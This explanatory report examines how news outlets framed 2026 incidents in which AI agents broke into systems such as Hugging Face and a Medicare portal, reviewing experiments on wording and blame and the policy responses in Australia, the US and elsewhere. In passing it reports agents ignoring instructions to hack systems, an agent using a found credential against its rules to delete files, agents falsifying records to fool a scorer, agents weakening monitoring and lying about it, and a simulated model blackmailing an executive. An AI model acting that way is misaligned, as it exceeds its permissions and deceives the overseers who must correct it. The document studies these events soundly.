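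*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the most recent large study, covers 12,924 English-language articles that 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI, and the other 4,000 served as a comparison. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated each article's moral in one sentence, reduced that sentence to a few keywords, and judged whether the article was negative, neutral or positive. People who checked the keywords for 100 articles found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, although the two models' rankings of keywords agreed only weakly to moderately.

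North American articles stood out for morals about risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation. Articles from the other regions more often had morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation. But North American journalism was gloomier in general:

| Estimated chance that an article is negative | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33% | 13–15% |
| Comparison articles | 41% | 15–25% |

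North American articles about AI were therefore less negative than the comparison articles from the same region. This is good evidence that American and Canadian journalists don't cover AI more negatively than other topics. However, the comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" and either mentioned it in passing or matched by accident, as articles about Air India did, so they are not a sample of all news.

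Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, and that the gap shrank to five points once they adjusted for how negative each article was. They take this as a sign that general negativity accounts for most of the difference. This inference is less convincing because a warning that AI is dangerous will usually make an article count as negative, so adjusting for negativity removes some of the caution they wanted to explain.

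Two studies examined which AI risks journalists cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries using a list of risks compiled at MIT. The share of articles covering each kind of risk differed significantly between countries, except for privacy and security. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that earlier research on whether an outlet's politics affects how it frames AI had mixed results. Neither finding is much evidence about coverage of agents in particular. MIT's list puts AI that pursues its own goals in the same broad category as AI that is merely unreliable, so a count of articles in that category would mix fear of escape with complaints about software that doesn't work.

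Fear of losing control of AI appeared in the news long before AI agents did. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of coverage in The New York Times. They found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for uses such as healthcare. So the story of a machine breaking free was already familiar by July 2026, and the attack gave journalists a real event to connect it to.

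### The trouble with "rogue"

The AP Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder on X on 23 September, two months after AP's headline about rogue models breaking free. AP wrote, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand", and told writers to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), AP recommends explaining what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

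The review's columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, supports this with a story about a young relative who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi using a last name and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The story works well as an argument against inflated language, but it is odd support for AP's rule because it depends on a child's ability to think and want things.

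People at AI companies objected strongly to the post. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic, who doubted that a style guide should make such confident claims about metaphysics, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thinks that AI systems clearly do think and understand. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had the best reply, which was that people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally, and that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning. All three work for companies that benefit when their products seem intelligent, but that doesn't weaken Shevlin's point.

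It applies especially well to "rogue", which doesn't have to imply a mind, as in "rogue wave". The word is useful because it concisely conveys that nobody ordered the act. It also avoids the false reassurance that Haggstrom sees in claims that the agents did not go rogue.

Critics object that "rogue" describes an agent's behaviour but leaves out where its power came from. Cybernetic Forests suggests that OpenAI's models were "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash'", which raises the question of who took off the leash. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) makes the same point about the PocketOS agent. The agent's written safety rules prohibited what it did, but an access token it had found allowed the action.

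That example shows the difference between breaking an instruction and getting past a barrier, both of which get called "rogue." The PocketOS agent broke its instructions but used a working credential. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ignored their instructions and also broke out through flaws that nobody had deliberately opened. "Rogue" therefore fits that attack much better than the British AI Security Institute's test, where the people in charge had given no such instruction and set no barrier.

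The word "rogue" also doesn't have to excuse anyone. Newspapers called Kweku Adoboli, who lost about $2 billion at the Swiss bank UBS, a rogue trader. British regulators still fined the bank nearly £30 million in 2012 for the weak controls that had allowed the losses. Readers can understand that an employee broke the rules and that the employer should have been watching, if the article includes both facts.

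Getting both into a headline is harder. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises writers to assign agency to the people who use systems and never to the systems, and accepts that the results can be clunky. Following this advice strictly might produce "OpenAI hacks Hugging Face", which names the responsible party but wrongly suggests that someone at the company meant to do it. "OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face in test, against instructions" names the company without suggesting that anyone there intended the hack, and it is no longer than AP's headline.

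## Whether wording changes what people believe

Critics of the word "rogue" assume that it changes what readers think about AI. Polls can't test this, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to read alarming stories about it. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different texts to read. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics and earlier fear of AI. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference.

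*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The audience had chosen to attend, and no second audience heard a different talk, so a change in their answers is weak evidence of how the same arguments would affect the general public.

The randomised experiments so far suggest that what a text reports affects opinion more than how human it makes the machine sound. But none of them used a news story about the 2026 break-ins.

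### The same facts in two styles

The two passages below are an invented illustration of how an editor can make the same event sound more or less human:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Human-like | The assistant was tidying a company's server when it got tired of waiting for permission. It remembered an old password, let itself in and decided to delete the customer files. |
| Plain | The company was using the software to tidy a server. Before any permission arrived, the software's next step was a login with an old stored password, which worked. A command from the software then deleted the customer files. |

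Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles in much the same way. For the plain version of each article, they replaced verbs that normally describe people and presented the AI system as a tool people use instead of as the one acting. For the human-like version, they did the reverse. In the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands how large language models "think", while in the plain version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

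Each participant read a packet of seven or eight pages. Four groups read explanatory articles about either large language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Netflix and Amazon, in a human-like or a plain version. A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks, including Anthropic's account of a simulation in which a model blackmailed an executive. The researchers recruited 900 Americans without a computing background through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

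Participants answered questions before and after reading. These were the average levels of agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about humans losing control of AI:

| Packet | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
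| Doomsday | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

The statements before the reading were easy to accept, such as that people may rely too much on AI. The ones afterwards were starker, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. The falls therefore don't mean that reading calmed people down, and only the differences between groups are informative.

The average change was −0.52 for the human-like packets and −0.55 for the plain ones, so human-like wording raised concern by about 0.03 points relative to plain wording. The p-values in the paper imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.15, which is consistent with no effect but not with a large one.

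The result is less certain for language models, the technology behind today's agents. Here human-like wording raised concern by about 0.12 points, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.28. This could easily be chance, or it could be a small real effect.

Human-like wording also made little or no difference to views on safety testing or on who is responsible when AI causes harm. On average, participants held the user most responsible and the AI system least responsible, whichever version they read.

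The paper reports its evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across both technologies, the answers about losing control were about seven times as probable if wording has no effect as if it has one. That ratio depends on the effect size the researchers expected, and they treated half a point as a small effect. Half a point seems too large to call small, since even the Doomsday packet shifted its readers' view of AI's impact on society by only 0.4 points. When the researchers halved the expected size, the Bayes factor for the language model articles fell to 1.09, which is practically no evidence either way. The intervals are a better guide, and they still rule out a dramatic effect.

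The subject of the articles mattered much more than their wording. Agreement that people could lose control fell by 0.35 points among those who read about language models and by 0.72 points among those who read about recommendation systems. This 0.37-point difference is about twelve times the estimated effect of wording.

The Doomsday packet probably increased concern about control too, although the paper calls this result inconclusive. The paper compares the group's answers before and after reading the packet, but the second survey used starker statements, which would hide a rise. Doomsday readers ended up more worried than the other groups. Their confidence in safety testing also fell by 0.32 points, while it rose in the other groups.

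The comprehension test removed 63 of the 400 people who read about language models but only 3 of the 100 who read the Doomsday packet. Excluding people after they have read different texts can make randomly assigned groups differ systematically, which could bias these comparisons between packets.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers pick up the language, by asking them to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. They report strong evidence that the Doomsday packet made people's descriptions more human-like, but their Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by their own threshold of 3.

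The study's biggest limitation for the "rogue" debate is its choice of texts. The articles in the four main packets were neutral explainers, and the interviews ended in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack became public. The phrase "the model decides" may be harmless in an explanation of how chatbots work but have a stronger effect on readers in a report of a break-in.

### An assistant that turns itself on

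Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, varied what the AI could do as well as how it was described. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In one version, Corion can't turn itself on and stays off until someone needs it. In the other, it turns itself on when a cool breeze lowers the room temperature, stops its calculations and decides to read about wind.

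The descriptions clearly worked. In the first experiment, readers rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other's at 12. The researchers then asked whether AI in general might harm people, and whether participants supported bans on some advanced forms of it. Three experiments tested the effect of autonomy. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% intervals, and the figures for the last two experiments are conversions from the published test statistics:

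| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.53) | 0.12 (−0.13 to 0.37) |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.38) | None detected, within about 0.2 of zero |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.21) | None detected, within about 0.1 of zero |

An effect of 0.28 is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would be more worried in about 58% of cases, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. In the largest experiment, the figure was only 53%.

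The experiments found no effect on support for bans, but there may have been a small one. People who saw more harm in AI supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Even if that link were entirely due to perceived harm increasing support for bans, a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in perceived harm would increase support by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which even the largest experiment was too small to detect.

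The questions about bans were also a poor match for Corion. One was about banning "AI-enhanced humans" and another about banning the development of sentient AI. Someone alarmed by an assistant that ignores its work has no particular reason to want either ban, but might well support requiring agents to have an off switch. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, a policy much closer to the threat participants had read about.

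The same paper also shows that a single experiment can mislead. In Experiment 2, describing Corion as sentient (able to feel) raised support for bans by 0.30 standard deviations. The same description lowered support in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4. The researchers suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT between the experiments may have changed how people reacted, or that labelling autonomy and sentience separately may have confused participants.

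Uneven exclusions weaken Experiment 4. An attention check removed 114 people who had read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, but only 9 to 22 from each of the other three groups. It is hard to know how this affected the results, but the effect on perceived harm only just reached statistical significance, so a small change in the data could make it non-significant.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

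Critics also fear that talk of rogue machines lets companies escape blame. A study of mock jurors is relevant, although it didn't vary the wording. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans on Prolific to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the AI system itself. Each participant judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's files.

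Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case (95% interval 29.5% to 42.6%). A juror who gave it only 2% counts toward that figure, so it doesn't measure how many mainly blamed the system. Some did give it most of the fault, including one who assigned it 65% because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another juror gave it 35%, reasoning that it could only delete files if the company's settings allowed it.

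The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again without it. In another of the cases, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. Three jurors started with exactly the same division and ended in different places:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
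| Juror A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the machine's entire share of the fault to the company. Juror B divided that share among everyone else in proportion to their existing fault. Juror C added more than the machine's share to the author and the editor, so the company ended up with less fault than it started with.

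In 71 of the 97 judgements that gave the AI system some fault, the victim, the user or both received extra blame. The number falls to 26 of 95 if spreading the extra blame proportionally, as Juror B did, is acceptable. The second figure better measures unfairness to victims and users, since courts often divide a missing party's share proportionally.

This part of the study wasn't randomised. Everyone heard that the AI system couldn't be at fault, and no comparison group divided the blame a second time with the system still included. Some of the changes may therefore have happened because people reconsidered their answers, regardless of what they had heard about the system.

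Jurors were randomly assigned different legal rules. Some learned that each party pays according to its share of the fault. Others learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives nothing to victims who are at least half at fault. The threshold rules moved judgements towards the side of the threshold that favours the victim by 3.9 percentage points on average (0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. Jurors mostly didn't adjust their view of who was at fault to get a particular payout.

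Jurors who thought of AI as more human-like were barely more inclined to blame it. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with seeing AI as able to plan and control itself and 0.11 with seeing it as able to feel, and both intervals included zero. Together with Hou and colleagues' finding on responsibility, this counts against the idea that human-like language protects companies by making people blame the machine.

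What the company did seems to matter more. Jurors gave the AI system some fault in 37% to 40% of judgements on the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm, compared with 10% to 16% on the other two. People may therefore blame the machine and its maker together, and a reader who calls an agent rogue may still hold the company responsible. This is only weak evidence, because the cases also differed in other ways.

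### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments tested warnings about AI instead of wording. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three studies in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI wiping out humanity, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines.

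Headlines about extinction made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, and both remained significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer significant after that correction.

The headlines did not consistently make people worry less about immediate harms, which they considered more likely than extinction throughout. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after the correction, and the effect did not appear in the third study. So there is little support for the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems,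 at least for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this leaves open whether such talk diverts regulators' attention and research funding.

The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group mixes the effect of the warning with the effect of reading about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a better control, a mainstream article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read either this article or one of three other readings.

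Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, has run the nearest thing to a test of the Hugging Face story. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to a script about AI risk. In late July, the script cited the heads of AI companies to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced those quotes with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

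This is plausible, since a real event is more concrete than an executive's prediction. But Engagious gives no figures, used different participants in each round, and didn't randomly assign them to scripts. The August script also changed in other ways, such as openly acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. The firm was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, so it had reason to welcome this result.

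One of its findings fits the Corion experiments. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If people already want safety rules, a frightening story can't increase their support much.

### From one reading to a summer of news

The experiments appear to clash, because autonomy made people more worried and human-like wording didn't. But an assistant that abandons its work really is less controllable than one that can't turn itself on, whereas an explainer written with different verbs describes the same machine. Expressing each effect as a share of the width of its scale allows a rough comparison:

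| What differed | Source | Opinion measured | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like or plain wording | Hou and colleagues | Losing control of AI | About 1% (−2% to 4%) |
| Language models or recommendation systems | Hou and colleagues | Losing control of AI | About 9% |
| Autonomous or non-autonomous assistant | Pauketat and colleagues | Harm from AI | About 3% to 8% |
| Extinction headlines or none | Hoes and Gilardi | AI's ability to cause catastrophe | About 3% to 7% |

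These experiments probably overstate the effect of a single news story. All the participants read their text once, often for money, and answered questions soon afterwards. Someone who has to pass a comprehension test reads more carefully than someone scrolling on a phone, and may guess what the researchers hope to find. The experiments also excluded competing messages, such as a company's reassurance or a friend's opinion that the danger is hype.

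The effect measured after one reading may still understate the effect of months of coverage. Suppose, as an invented example, that one reading raises concern by 0.3 points and half of the effect fades each week. After four weeks, only about 0.02 points remain. But if a person reads a similar story every week, their concern just after each reading eventually levels off at about 0.6 points above where it started, twice the effect of a single reading. Nobody knows the real rate of fading, because none of these studies reports asking its participants again later.

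Earlier coverage of AI could also hide an effect of wording. In the wording experiment, 74% of participants already used AI at least occasionally, and many had presumably read for years about chatbots that "think" and "learn". Seven pages of plain language may not undo the influence of that coverage.

Researchers could test the effect of wording directly by giving each person one of four versions of a report on the Hugging Face attack, with or without the word "rogue" and with or without the fact that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards. They would ask about fear, blame and support for particular rules, and ask again a month later. Mentioning the safeguards might well matter more than using the word "rogue", because it adds a fact about the company. Researchers would need about 1,600 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations,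 roughly the size of the effect in the largest Corion experiment.

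## Whether incidents change what governments do

By November 2026, Australia had announced an AI safety regulator, a US Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on rogue agents, and the White House had signed a voluntary accord with six companies. These actions followed the summer's break-ins, including the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't show the break-ins caused them. Researchers can't test this with an experiment, as they can when they give participants different texts to read. The available evidence consists of dates, official statements and records of what governments were already planning.

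### Why some accidents lead to laws

Governments can deal seriously with only a few problems at a time, and political scientists call the competition for their attention agenda setting. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains that a new law becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. These conditions usually coincide only briefly. Advocates often have a proposal ready years in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

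A focusing event can create an opening for policy change. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland uses the term for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Congress, which had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade, passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Hurricanes did far more damage than oil spills but changed policy less, partly because there was no comparable group of organised advocates using them to push for change.

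Public attention often fades before anyone passes a law. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, Anthony Downs described how the public usually becomes alarmed, demands action, learns what the action would require, and loses interest. Officials can speed up this loss of interest by holding a hearing or setting up a task force, because people then feel that someone is dealing with the problem.

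Two studies have measured how news coverage affects official attention. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or other big news, probably because those events displaced coverage of the disaster. Walgrave, Soroka and Nuytemans (2008) found that news coverage in Belgium influenced parliament more than it influenced the government. Neither study is about AI, but they make it plausible that coverage of rogue agents would lead to speeches more often than to new rules.

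### Three tests

A claim that an incident caused a policy should pass three tests:

- *Timing.* Officials knew about the incident before they made the decision.
- *Citation.* They gave the incident as a reason for it.
- *Rival causes.* Earlier plans, party politics, lobbying and other events explain the decision less well.

The timing test depends on when officials learned of an incident, which can be long after it happened. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but it can't have influenced any government before September. The citation test is the easiest to pass by accident, since a politician who has wanted a law for years will naturally mention the latest incident. The policy's content is also useful evidence. If a new rule addresses an unusual feature of the incident that earlier plans ignored, the incident probably influenced it.

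### The laws that came first

Several rules that people now discuss alongside the incidents were adopted before them, so they can't have been a response. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The US executive order that asks developers to give the government early access to their top models dates from June 2026, a month before Hugging Face found an intruder.

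According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), that order describes its framework as voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. The administration was willing to take drastic steps before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the message board, which complicates the idea that the summer's incidents prompted a passive American government to act.

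The attack's influence is harder to judge in Illinois. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the same month OpenAI admitted its role, so the attack could conceivably have influenced the decision to sign, but it is very unlikely to have influenced the bill's text. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed after 31 May cannot take effect until the following June unless three-fifths of each house vote for an earlier date. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, which suggests that legislators passed it by the end of May.

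The European Union gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's admission. Legislators had set that date in the AI Act of 2024, so the timing was not a response to the admission.

### Would anyone have had to report these cases?

The earlier laws do require incident reports, but they have a much narrower idea of an incident than the one in the news. California's SB 53 obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four things:

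- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

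Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, in the Medicare case or at PocketOS, so the first three categories don't apply. The fourth might apply to Hugging Face, because some of the agents falsified their own records during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company, and that small trial edits don't show a greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in the cases it described in October seem closer to what the legislators had in mind, especially the one that falsely denied doing so.

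| Rule | Adopted | Deadline | Would the 2026 cases count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 15 days | Mostly not, though deceiving the developer might |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably much as in California |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguably, but less clearly for unreleased models |
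| Australian proposal | Recommended in 2026, not yet law | Not yet set | Yes, if the law follows the recommendation |

New York uses the same term as California and largely modelled the final version of its law on SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike an incident report, an audit might reveal weak monitoring before it leads to a break-in.

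OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August and a 15-day rule by 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. Either report would have gone to an office in California or New York, because these laws require a developer to inform its regulator, not the people whose computers its agent entered.

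### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's planned AI safety regulator is the policy most likely to have been caused by an incident. On 10 November the government announced plans for the regulator, which could "enforce significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models.

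The announcement passes the timing test, as the breach became public on 24 September. It also does well on citation. At the press conference, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", and the government released 18 recommendations from a review it had commissioned. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), states in its first sentence that the OpenAI incident triggered the review.

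Causes other than the breach had more influence on Australia's plans for AI laws than the announcement suggests. In April, the government told a Senate committee that its approach to AI would "continue to build on" existing legal frameworks (Australian Government, 2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that by September the government was already preparing AI-specific laws for 2027, and that it had taken a tougher tone on regulation even before the breach. The move towards these laws therefore began before the government knew that an agent had been inside one of its websites. The Hugging Face attack may have encouraged the move, but so may Australia's long-running disputes with technology companies over copyright, data centres and children's use of social media.

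Ministers also had other reasons to worry about cybersecurity. In October, officials took down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Late that month, Australia warned of "unprecedented" AI-powered cyberattacks (Euronews, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI-powered cyberattacks. Here’s why*, 2026). An earlier Australian Government advisory, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, had told agencies to expect a "vulnerability storm" as AI made old weaknesses more dangerous.

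The incident's influence is clearer in the details of the recommendations. The third is to consider mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". A general cybersecurity law would be unlikely to mention misaligned behaviour, and the main complaint in this case was OpenAI's 84 days of silence. The review also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a novel incident like this one. Officials didn't consider its wider implications early on because they were unsure how novel it was.

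The review also recommends a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would make a company guilty if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company was careless, but not what the agent meant to do. Existing hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended, and no person at OpenAI intended to enter the portal. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

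The breach probably caused the review and shaped the proposals on reporting and criminal law, and it may have brought the regulator forward. It is probably not why Australia wants AI laws, and it has not yet led to one. The government says it accepts all 18 recommendations, but several only require it to "consider" or "explore" something, which it can do without changing anything.

Australia also wants to exchange staff with AI companies and encourage them to do research in the country, partly to gain leverage over them. These are the first two recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic both have partners planning very large data centres in Australia, and The Straits Times quotes experts who expect the breach to make "social licence", or public acceptance, matter more in planning decisions on such projects. Planning approval gives a government leverage only if the company still wants to build.

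### Three weeks in Washington

American politicians responded to the attack on Hugging Face in two bursts. The first brought the AI Kill Switch Act, which appeared so soon after OpenAI's admission that its sponsors had almost certainly been working on it already. This is very much how Kingdon thought politics worked, with the solution waiting for its problem. The second burst came in September:

| Date | Event |
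|---|---|
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley writes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open a probe |
| 13 September | NPR reports that President Trump is playing down calls for an AI slowdown |
| 19 September | Trump announces an "AI Force" |
| 28 September | Andrew Ferguson's warning to AI companies is in the news |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee holds its hearing on rogue AI |
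| By 1 October | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a liability bill |

Hawley wrote in his letter that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the probe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He was probably referring to OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, which had come out two weeks before. If so, the investigation influenced him more than the attack did, which is a good argument for letting outsiders investigate. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions that week.

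The Senate hearing on 30 September was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as the hearing's central example. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked for strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even without proof that it had been careless. Ohm thought existing law might already apply to OpenAI, but expected years of confusing cases first. The day before the hearing, a nonprofit had asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

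Much of the discussion was about China. Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Senator Ruben Gallego found it hard to believe that a country that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His point about rogue agents is fair, but it doesn't answer Ernst's, because China could control its agents tightly and still build better models.

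Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill from Hawley and Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. The bill followed the July attack, which involved hacking by agents. But Hawley had already co-sponsored a bill on loss of control in 2025, so the attack more plausibly explains the new bill's emphasis on hacking and the attention it received than his interest in the subject.

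It may not become law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks significant safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident. On this view, the summer's break-ins were not major enough. That may be right, but it is too early to count the lack of a law as evidence for it. Congress took 17 months to legislate after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and only four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's admission.

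One sign to watch is whether people organise around the incidents, which they did not do after hurricanes. Some of this is happening. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues for an investigation of systemic failures, leading to regulation. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that a new movement called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

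### "Policing each other"

The White House had the same information as Congress and mostly drew the opposite conclusion. Trump accused "negative forces" of predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News) quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) points out that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more concerned.

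Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that companies could just stop if they really believed they were building something unsafe, and that nobody needed to force them. 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports his remarks. His answer doesn't address the companies' usual explanation, which is that a developer who stops alone lets a competitor who may be less careful take the lead.

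Still, the incidents may have helped cause two of the administration's actions. The same article reports that Trump's AI Force would coordinate the response to cases of AI getting out of control. In October, Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* described what looks like the same body with a new name and a broader purpose, covering federal policy and relations with industry. The original purpose is more closely related to the incidents.

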